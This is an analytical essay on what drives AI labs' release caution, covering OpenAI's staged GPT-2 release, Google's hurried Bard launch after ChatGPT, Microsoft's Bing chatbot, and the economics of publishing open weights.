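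Other groups had built larger models before OpenAI finished its staged release. The chip company NVIDIA trained one with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the full GPT-2. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had continued with its stages to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". By then withholding the full model could no longer keep the technology from a determined user, and the last part of the delay served mainly to set an example.

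### The case for legal form

A nonprofit could afford an experiment that earned it no money, and OpenAI had said in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns. Because the charter predates GPT-2, it is fairly strong evidence of caution. If OpenAI's legal form affected its release decisions, the effect should be visible in how it released GPT-2.

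On 11 March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI (2019) announced a capped-profit company that would employ most of its staff and raise money from investors. On 22 July, OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's investment. Neither event visibly sped up the release of GPT-2. OpenAI released three of the four versions, including the one it had most wanted to withhold, after it had taken on investors, and it released them months apart.

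But control of OpenAI changed much less than its legal form. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, and only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake. When investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only members without a stake could vote. Investors also signed agreements that put the charter ahead of their returns. The continuity therefore counts against the idea that outside investors are enough to make a lab hurry, but it is consistent with a nonprofit board being able to restrain them.

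It is a weak test even of that, because the nine-month delay cost investors almost nothing, and a board that cared only about profit could have accepted it. OpenAI wrote in March that it would focus on developing technology rather than commercial products, and in July that it intended to license some of its technology to cover costs. Nobody was waiting to buy GPT-2, no competitor was taking customers from OpenAI with a similar product, and publishing the weights for free would have earned no revenue.

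Organisations with other legal forms also held back models in 2019. Ai2, a nonprofit, worked with the University of Washington on a staged release of Grover, a model that both generates and detects fake news. Hugging Face, a private company, chose not to release a large chatbot model based on GPT-2. AI21, a startup, published only a version of its text generator about as large as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. These companies may have been following OpenAI's example, so it is unclear what they would have done without it. Still, their decisions show that a lab did not need to be a nonprofit to act cautiously when caution required little sacrifice.

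### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract attention. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among language researchers as largely negative. Some claimed the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except media hype. In a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub, the machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. The AI researcher Mark Riedl called the announcement a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because the work was good, withholding it made it seem more important, and the lab could talk about saving the world.

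Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI had given a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration of the model while withholding it from other researchers. That choice makes the charge that OpenAI was seeking attention more plausible. Even without a product, OpenAI had something to gain from attention, since it announced a month later that it would need to invest billions of dollars. According to AInauten's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, John Thickstun made the financial version of the charge in 2026, arguing that investors who hear that a lab's AI is dangerous will also take it to be powerful.

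Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Some outsiders accepted this argument but doubted that GPT-2 needed a staged release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought it was not very useful for a model so easy to copy but might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran Ai2, praised the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

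Etzioni's distinction seems right. Publicity could explain the February announcement, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI spent months negotiating research agreements, studying detection, and monitoring forums, since most of that work attracted far less attention. OpenAI also published findings that made its fears look less urgent. It could have wanted attention and also been worried about misuse.

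Clark later became more doubtful about acting on such forecasts. In a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he wrote that the risks people foresee will eventually arrive, but that he and others had a poor record of judging the timing, scale and severity. By then, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

### GPT-3 and the 2016 emails

OpenAI's next major language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which became the company's first commercial product. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and, after GPT-2, did not publish the weights of another large language model until 2025.

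OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The first was that the revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights, whereas smaller businesses could use an API. The third was that OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily.

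OpenAI had a sound safety argument for keeping GPT-3's weights private. Fake news had been one of its main worries about GPT-2, and with GPT-3 it could review each customer's application before launch and cut off anyone who produced spam or harassment. But the same control also let OpenAI charge for every use. Concern about either misuse or revenue would have been enough reason to keep the weights private, so the decision is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

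Decisions that cost OpenAI money are more informative. OpenAI began with a private trial while tens of thousands of people applied for access, and it refused uses it considered too risky. It gave up some early revenue by setting these limits, which suggests that safety had some influence, although a new service may also restrict access because it lacks the capacity to serve everyone. In September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. The deal expanded access through a paying partner, while the weights remained unavailable to the public.

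The change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 also conflicts with a simple version of the legal-form view. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it announced GPT-2, and it later published the model's weights. It withheld the weights of GPT-3, which it sold after taking investors' money. If keeping weights secret always indicated caution, OpenAI would have become more cautious as it became more commercial. But GPT-3 was much more capable, so greater danger could also explain the change.

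OpenAI's founders had discussed becoming less open long before they had a product. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the rival lab DeepMind, sent Elon Musk an essay warning that publishing AI openly could be dangerous. Musk, then a co-chair of OpenAI, forwarded the warning to Ilya Sutskever, its research director. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the technology but that OpenAI did not have to share the science, and Musk answered "Yup".

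OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange after Musk sued it, to show that he had known its mission did not require publishing everything. The quotation in the main text of its post left out Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", which appears in the fuller version in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). The emails make it less likely that OpenAI invented its safety argument to justify selling GPT-3. But they also show that while OpenAI was still a nonprofit, its founders saw a practical use for openness and expected to abandon it.

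In 2016 Sutskever worried that AI might improve very suddenly, and that openness would then help an unscrupulous group with enough computing power build an unsafe system. In 2025 OpenAI gave a similar explanation for GPT-2, writing that it had treated the model with "outsized caution" because it expected progress to come in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left the company, wrote on X that no part of the decision rested on that assumption. The 2019 documents support him. In them, OpenAI justified withholding GPT-2 by citing the risk of fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam, none of which required a sudden leap in AI.

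## The view that competition decides, and Google's launch of Bard

For almost three years Google kept its best chatbots from the general public. Then, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google prepared and released one in under four months, over the objections of two of its own reviewers. People who think competition explains release caution treat this reversal as some of their best evidence, because Google had not been sold or changed its legal form.

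The theory that competition decides when a product is released concerns incumbents, firms that already dominate a profitable market. An incumbent has little reason to launch a risky new product that could damage its existing business while its customers have nowhere better to go. Once a rival offers such a product, the incumbent may lose customers by waiting, so it hurries to release its own. On this view, it makes little difference whether a trust, a founder or ordinary shareholders choose the directors.

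Google had two commercial reasons to hold back a chatbot, as the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz explained in December 2022. False or hateful answers could damage a brand it had spent decades building, whereas a newer company might accept complaints in exchange for growth. A good chatbot could also reduce Google's advertising income, which was more than 80% of its revenue, because people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on ads. Many people asked whether this was Google's "Kodak moment", after the camera company that digital photography ruined, though an article in The Conversation said the comparison might be overstated.

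An invented example shows how a rival can change a company's decision to launch. A chatbot would earn a search company $1 billion but cost it $3 billion in lost advertising. It also carries a one-in-ten chance of a scandal costing $20 billion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Launching would leave the company $4 billion worse off, so it waits. Then a rival launches a similar chatbot, and the company expects to lose $10 billion in business if it does nothing. Launching its own chatbot would reduce that loss to $2 billion. Added to the original $4 billion, this brings the cost of launching to $6 billion, compared with $10 billion for waiting, so the company launches even though the product is as dangerous as before.

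A company that delays a chatbot to protect its advertising revenue, rather than to prevent harm, is not showing release caution, even though the delay looks the same from outside. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post article from May 2023, that Google had held back because it was unwilling to undermine its existing revenue, not because it was cautious. By then he had left Google and ran a competing chatbot company, so he had an interest in describing Google's restraint unfavourably.

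### Meena and LaMDA, 2020 to 2022

In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) reported how often human raters found its replies sensible and specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, against 86% for people. Raters marked down replies that seemed factually wrong, but the score did not measure whether a reply was harmful. Google said it was not offering a public demonstration because it was difficult to make the model safe and unbiased.

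Meena's developers wanted to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Gaurav Nemade, then a product manager on the project, Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. His account appears in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article.

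Two of the researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, kept pressing for a release. They had renamed the chatbot LaMDA and trained it with more data and computing power. They asked Google to let outside researchers use it, offer a public demonstration, and build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not approve a public version. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, which released its own chatbots the following year. Shazeer later said they thought they would have "more luck launching stuff as a startup".

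The same two people thus released similar technology within about a year of leaving Google, which had a search business to protect. They had already wanted to release it while at Google, so the obstacle must have been the company's leaders rather than their own doubts. Current and former employees told the Journal that years of controversy over AI had made executives wary that a public demonstration might hurt Google's reputation and search advertising. A bad answer would often have harmed both users and Google, so it is hard to tell which harm worried the executives more.

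Google also had sound technical reasons to wait. *LaMDA* (2022), the research paper on the model, reported that known sources supported only 73.2% of the responses in which the model made claims about the world. The paper described the model as "still far from" human performance on safety and on backing up its claims, and as a recipe for eventually making versions fit for products.

Google was moving slowly towards a release of LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google dismissed after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, told the Journal that the company had considered releasing a version in May 2022 but decided against it when his claims caused internal controversy. In August, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*, Google began admitting small groups of Android users in the United States to three guided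 demonstrations, one of them a conversation about dogs. This format left little room for embarrassing answers. By October, Google (2022) considered outside feedback the most helpful next step in improving the model.

### The "code red"

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since its own model, LaMDA, had existed for some time. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the company faced more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was moving more conservatively. He also said the technology was not yet ready for a broad release, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

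That same month Google's management declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Pichai reassigned teams to develop and release AI products. He also invited the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time at the company since 2019, to review its plans. The New York Times, in an article reprinted in Khaleej Times, described a slide presentation it had obtained on the new approach. According to the slides, Google had set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" to push the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner, and would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

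Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, took the same message to the executives who reviewed advanced technology. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting and described it to her staff, and the Times reviewed a recording of her account. She said Walker told the executives that releasing AI was the company's priority, asked for their concerns and said, "Let's get in line." Some replied that they would maintain safety standards, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of the Times article.

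The most direct evidence of Google's motive is an internal memo that CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* reported in January. The memo began "As a result of ChatGPT", and in it managers told the LaMDA team to put a response to ChatGPT ahead of other projects. They wrote it to direct their staff before the launch, so it is better evidence than an explanation prepared for the press afterwards.

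The slides also show that Google gave priority to accuracy, safety and preventing misinformation in its planned demonstration of chatbot search. Its standard was lower for other products, where it would try only to limit such problems. This is what the theory predicts, because a failure in search would have done the most damage to Google's existing business. But search also reaches billions of people who rely on it for facts, so a company concerned only about its users might have made the same choice.

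### The announcement and the launch

Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) wrote that Google would give Bard to trusted testers first and to the public within weeks.

Bard then made a mistake in Google's own promotional video, answering that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first such image in 2004, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. On 8 February Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9%, and the company lost $100 billion in market value. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, the Reuters reporters Coulter and Bensinger attributed the fall to the mistake and to a disappointing event that Google held the same day,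 which together fed worries that it was losing ground to Microsoft. The wrong answer therefore does not account for the whole fall, but the fall does show that Google's leaders faced pressure from investors both to avoid mistakes and to keep up with competitors.

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. People in the United States and the United Kingdom could sign up for access, and Google planned to add other countries.

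### Warnings from staff

Four weeks later Bloomberg published an investigation of the launch, based on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former Google workers. Insurance Journal ran it in full as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google had asked employees to test Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death.

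In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. In March members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they warned that Bard might do harm and judged it unready for launch. Bloomberg's sources said that Gennai overruled them, and Google launched the chatbot shortly afterwards.

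Google had begun to relax its standards months earlier. It scored products on how ready they were for release, and in a December meeting Gennai suggested that some compromises might be needed to speed up launches. A product still had to score 100% on child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she thought 80% or 85% might be enough, rather than 99%. Safety and ethics staff told Bloomberg that the company had instructed them not to get in the way of the new AI tools or try to kill them.

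These accounts have some weaknesses. People who talk to reporters about their employer are often unhappy with it, and 18 people are a tiny fraction of Google's workforce. The testers' complaints also don't show how often Bard gave dangerous answers. Google asked about 80,000 employees to try it, according to Futurism, and even a fairly good chatbot would give some alarming answers in a test that large.

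The central allegation has better support. The New York Times separately interviewed 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft and examined internal documents, though some of its sources may have been the same people. Two of those interviewed said that two reviewers had recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai had removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai disputed playing down the risks but did not deny changing the document.

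### Google's defence

Gennai told Bloomberg that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in research, product and business. She said this group, not she alone, had decided on a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and suitable disclaimers. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether it should go ahead.

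Google did limit the launch. It required users to sign up, restricted the number of exchanges in each conversation, and kept Bard on a separate site from its search engine. A notice warned that Bard would not always be right. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) admitted that Bard could state falsehoods confidently and gave an example of a plant whose scientific name Bard got wrong. Google also moved from guided demonstrations to trusted testers and then to sign-ups in two countries, which resembled a staged release. Some Google employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

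The word "experiment" warned users, but employees said Google's leaders had decided that the public might also forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it one. By Gennai's own account, the label also meant that reviewers could not recommend against a launch. Removing that option would be reasonable for a small trial with volunteers who understood the risks, but anyone in two large countries could join the waiting list for Bard. The reviewers had also seen the planned safeguards and still considered the chatbot unready.

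Google also defended its earlier restraint. A spokesman told the Journal that there was a large gap between a research prototype and a product safe enough for daily use, and that Google had to be more thoughtful than smaller startups. This explanation fits the company's conduct up to 2022 better than its actions in the following four months.

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft was also a large listed company, but it was a challenger in search. Bing handled about 3% of the world's searches and Google about 92%, according to TechCrunch's *Google is losing control*. If one percentage point of all searches moved from Google to Bing, Bing would grow by about a third and Google would lose about 1% of its traffic. Microsoft therefore had a lot to gain from a chatbot that changed how people searched, and little search revenue to lose if the product embarrassed the company.

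Microsoft introduced its chatbot on 7 February, six weeks before Google opened Bard. Microsoft's chatbot ran on several technologies from Microsoft and OpenAI, including GPT-4, according to Microsoft (2023). Early users soon got disturbing replies from it. Fortune (2023) reported that it compared an Associated Press journalist to Hitler and urged a New York Times journalist to end his marriage. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long conversations could confuse the underlying model.

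About ten months before Google's reviewers objected to Bard, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in writing that the technology behind the company's planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking. In the autumn Microsoft began breaking up one of its largest ethics teams, and in March it laid off the remaining members. That month Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later, because the first company to launch would win in the long run. Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that the company remained committed to it.

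The theory correctly predicts that Microsoft would move first. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, had decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready, so Microsoft did not need ChatGPT's success to prompt it. But Microsoft differed from Google in other ways. It had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and could use that company's models. It also had valuable products outside search and a reason to fear embarrassment, having withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler. Comparing the two companies therefore supports the theory less strongly than comparing Google at different times.

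### The same owners before and after

Google's reversal is the cleanest early comparison because most of the factors usually offered as explanations stayed the same. Tabahriti noted in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that Page and Brin, who together held the largest block of votes, were still on Alphabet's board in January 2023.

| | Before ChatGPT | By March 2023 |
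| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest block of votes | Page and Brin | Page and Brin |
| Chief executive | Pichai | Pichai |
| Published AI principles | Those of 2018 | Those of 2018 |
| Chatbot technology | LaMDA | A smaller version of LaMDA |
| Public access | Guided demonstrations for small groups | Open conversation, by sign-up in two countries |
| Attitude to review | Leaders cited safety and fairness in refusing a release | Leaders set up a fast track and launched despite a negative review |

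Legal form cannot explain a change that happened while legal form stayed the same. The founders did become more involved, but at Pichai's invitation and because of ChatGPT, so their return was a result of the competitive threat, not an independent cause.

The order in which the labs launched also counts against the view that governance decides. On that view, Google should have released a comparable chatbot before OpenAI did, because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Google had the technology early enough. Suleyman, by then the head of Microsoft's AI business, called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT" in ITPro's *'LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT'*. Yet OpenAI launched first, and Google followed only when it felt threatened.

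Google's case shows that a company can become much less cautious without any change of ownership, but governance could still affect how one responds to a threat. Google's reviewers worked for the executives who wanted to launch Bard, and those executives could overrule them. If a body outside Google's management had been able to halt the release, as OpenAI's safety committee can today, the reviewers' objections might have delayed it.

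OpenAI later faced a similar threat under a different legal form, as a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit. In December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3. Goldman (2025) reported that his memo promised a new reasoning model the following week. The nonprofit parent evidently did not stop OpenAI's management from reacting to a rival as urgently as Google had. But a quick launch can still be careful, and the memo does not establish that OpenAI shortened any safety test.

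### Whether the technology or the public had changed

Google might have released Bard in 2023 simply because its chatbot had become good enough. The company said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, and its guided demonstrations in 2022 suggest it was already preparing for wider use. Employees who tested an early version of Bard in January 2023 noticed its answers improving within weeks.

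Given the timing, this explanation is unlikely to account for most of the change. Dean considered the technology unready for a broad release in December, and the reviewers still considered Bard unready in March. Google also launched Bard with what Pichai called a "much smaller" version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and so could serve more people. The LaMDA researchers had found that larger versions were better at supporting their claims with sources, so the switch probably did not help accuracy, though later training may have made up some of the difference. Google found in its own analysis that its tools were worse than OpenAI's at identifying hateful, sexual or violent content. The company told the Journal that it wanted to give Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. If Bard did improve that winter, it was partly because Google had moved staff onto it in response to ChatGPT.

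ChatGPT may instead have made the public more tolerant of mistakes. Millions of people had used a chatbot that often made things up, and most seemed to enjoy it. A company that had feared for its reputation could reasonably conclude that mistakes would now do it less harm. Google came close to giving this explanation when it told the Journal that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products and that there was now a lot of excitement. The employees' account of the "experiment" label also suggests this explanation.

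This explanation is probably partly right, but it doesn't explain Google's hurry. If mistakes had only become less damaging, Google could have launched Bard at its usual pace, without an emergency or a fast track for reviews. Greater tolerance of mistakes would not have protected its advertising either. Even with no risk of scandal, the search company in the invented example would be $2 billion worse off if it launched without a rival.

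Image generators offer a rough way to separate the two explanations. By December 2022, more than 3 million people had used OpenAI's DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions, so the public had already shown it would accept flawed AI products. DALL-E posed no obvious threat to search, and Google had not yet put a consumer-friendly generative AI tool into its own products. After ChatGPT appeared, Google assigned employees to build image tools as well and planned to present one in May. Public tolerance of image generators had not been enough to make Google hurry, but the threat to its main business sped up even its work on image tools, which had little to do with search. The comparison is imperfect because people may forgive a strange picture more readily than a false answer.

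## The view that labs behind the leaders release open weights

Pressure from OpenAI hurried Google into launching Bard, but Google did not publish the model's weights. Other labs with stronger rivals have published theirs. One explanation is that a leading lab would lose much of its income by publishing weights, while a challenger has little income to lose and can gain users, outside developers and influence. On this view, whether a lab publishes weights depends on its competitive position, not on who owns the lab.

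Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls a similar motive "strategic market openness", meaning that AI firms open their models to compete for technological leadership. Foster's account is conceptual and does not measure how strong the motive is.

### Lost sales and adoption

A lab that publishes weights loses some sales, because customers can run the model themselves or pay another company to host it. The lab can still sell access to the model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and also charges companies to run them on its cloud service. The lab also gains from wider adoption, as programmers build tools for its model, researchers improve it, and some users go on to buy the lab's other products.

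In this invented example, publishing the weights would cost either lab 60% of its profit from selling access:

| | Leader | Challenger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly profit from selling access | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Loss from publishing the weights | $3 billion | $30 million |
| Gain from wider adoption | $500 million | $200 million |
| Net result of publishing | $2.5 billion worse off | $170 million better off |

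The leader keeps its weights private and the challenger publishes its own. If the challenger's profit from access later grew to $400 million, publishing would cost it $240 million, more than the $200 million it gains, and it would stop publishing. On this view, therefore, a lab will keep the weights of its best models private as it catches up.

Neither lab in the example considers harm, though a real challenger may publish after concluding that its model is safe.

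A challenger may also benefit from damaging the leaders' business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry fear that cheap, capable open models will make AI models interchangeable, so that customers choose on price. The paper says this would be disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins.

Open models attract users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many labs' models, had open weights. But OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and Mozilla campaigns for open source. Mozilla's survey of developers also found that projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those with closed models.

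### A formal model of fees and openness

Xu and colleagues (revised November 2026) analyse a related decision mathematically. In their analysis, an incumbent developer supplies an AI model to a deployer, which adapts it into an application for users. In a second period, an entrant offers the deployer a competing AI model.

In the first period, the incumbent sets a high or low fee per unit of use and decides how open to be. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the AI model. A better application attracts more use, which earns the incumbent more in fees. Reaching quality Q costs the deployer c × Q² ÷ (1 + openness), where c is a constant, so greater openness lowers the cost of adaptation. In the second period, both developers offer new terms, and the deployer chooses between them.

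The incumbent's openness also helps the entrant, because the deployer can reuse published tools and technical details when it adapts the entrant's model. However, the experience the deployer gained from using the incumbent's model helps only with that model. If both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the deployer stays with the incumbent when k × Q is at least the incumbent's first-period openness. Here Q is the application's quality in the first period, and k measures how much using the model reduces the later cost of adapting it.

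This gives the incumbent three strategies. In Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens fully to increase use in the first period, and accepts that it will lose the deployer in the second. In Defend, it charges the high fee but opens only as far as it can without losing the deployer. In Dominate, it charges the low fee, so the deployer uses the model heavily and gains a lot of experience with it. The incumbent can then be more open than in Defend and still keep the deployer.

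The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to three values of k, using the settings from one of their illustrations. Full openness is 1.5, and the units are arbitrary.

| Value of k | Most profitable strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Incumbent's profit over both periods | Deployer's second-period choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 7.8 | Entrant |
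| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 7.9 | Incumbent |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 9.0 | Incumbent |

As experience becomes more valuable, openness first falls sharply and then recovers. An incumbent may therefore open up either because it expects to lose its customers or because their experience ties them to its product. This conflicts with the idea that a leader always does best by staying closed.

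The model supports the view about challengers only indirectly, because it is mainly about an incumbent's choice. The entrant opens fully, but only because the model ends after the second period and leaves it no later business to protect. "Openness" also includes documentation, tools and licence terms, so a lab could become more open in this sense without publishing weights. The deployer pays the incumbent's fee however open the incumbent's AI model is, so the analysis leaves out the sales lost when users download weights to avoid paying, on which the simpler argument depends. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two AI models are about equally capable, and do not consider safety.

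*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the view. In its model, a developer shares revenue with a specialist company that adapts its AI model. The more open the developer is, the more of this revenue it gives up in return for a better reputation. It generally prefers to keep a better model closed, because people will pay for it even without the specialist's improvements. It partly opens a weak model to make adoption cheaper. Qiu and colleagues compare this with Google's practice of publishing less capable models alongside its closed ones.

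Their model has no rival developer, however, so it links openness to an AI system's capability rather than to whether the lab is ahead. It also includes a cost of managing safety risks that rises with both capability and openness. The developer therefore closes a strong system partly because it is dangerous, and not only to avoid losing sales.

### Open releases by labs with different owners

Mistral, a French startup funded by venture capital, published the weights of its first model in September 2023, when it was far behind OpenAI. It presented open models as an alternative to an emerging oligopoly in AI. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large, which it ranked just behind OpenAI's GPT-4, and sold access without publishing the weights. It kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in 2025, but published the weights of Mistral Large 3 that December. Amazon (2026) lists Mistral Large 4 among the open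 models it tested, with a score of 59.1 on the coding test DeepSWE, compared with 71.3 for Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5. As the view predicts, Mistral closed its best model when it was near the leaders and opened a later one when it was further behind.

DeepSeek's owner could afford to give models away. Liang Wenfeng launched the company in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026). In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said that keeping a model closed gave only temporary protection from competitors, while DeepSeek lost little by being open and found it easier to attract talent. In January 2025 the company published R1, a model that works through problems step by step. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that R1 came out 130 days after the first closed model with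 an equal or better score.

The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) that DeepSeek still publishes its weights but not all of the techniques it uses to run its models efficiently. It adds that DeepSeek's prices are so low that other companies can hardly profit from hosting its models, although the free versions still draw away some paying users. DeepSeek became the most requested lab on OpenRouter on 3 August 2026, and on 16 August it raised its prices for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, by Mozilla's figures. This is consistent with using openness to win customers before charging them more, but also with a shortage of computing power.

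New investors have not visibly changed DeepSeek's open-weights policy. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that a June funding round left Liang in control. According to Huxiu, he holds an 84.29% stake, and most outside investors received no votes and must hold their shares for five years. DeepSeek has not confirmed these terms. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes a later round that included state-backed institutions. These investors may eventually want more revenue than an open model can earn.

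Alibaba is a listed company with a large cloud business, so it can profit when people use its models even if it gives away the weights. Xu and colleagues note that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026. That month Alibaba promised to publish the weights of its most capable model, Qwen3.8-Max. Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026) described the aim as lowering costs and removing barriers for developers. Four days after the announcement, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) said the company planned to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from its next open model.

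In November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a change from earlier Qwen flagships, although Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba promised to release smaller versions of Qwen4. Alibaba seems to have closed its flagship before it clearly led even the open models. It said the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests, which would suggest it had caught up with the leaders, but Stan reports mixed results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, behind both Opus 5.5 (59.6) and the open Chinese model Kimi K3.1 (67.2).

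Qwen4-Max also cost international customers 25% less per unit of text than Qwen3.8-Max. Less openness and a lower price would fit a move from the Harvest strategy to the Dominate strategy in Xu and colleagues' model. But they warn that such observations cannot establish which strategy a company is following, because differences in capability or marketing could produce the same pattern.

Elon Musk's lab xAI published the weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024. Grok-1 was weaker than GPT-4. Musk had sued OpenAI less than three weeks earlier, partly for abandoning openness, so publishing the weights also protected him from a charge of hypocrisy. In 2025 Musk said xAI's general policy was to open each version of Grok once its successor was fully available. xAI published Grok 2.5 that August, when it was already selling Grok 4, which it kept closed. The licence for Grok 2.5 barred people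 from using the model to train others, so the release helped rivals less than a fully permissive one would have.

OpenAI was a leading lab when it released the weights of its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. The larger performed about as well as o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI already sold, and two days later OpenAI launched the much stronger GPT-5 without releasing its weights. OpenAI said it wanted people, including those with little money, to be able to run and customise models on their own equipment, and wanted more open models to come from the United States. DeepSeek probably influenced the decision. Days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

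The release of gpt-oss also shows caution. Altman postponed it in July 2025 for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it was still below the company's threshold for high risk. Commercial reasons can explain why OpenAI chose to release a model that would cost it few sales, but they explain this testing less well.

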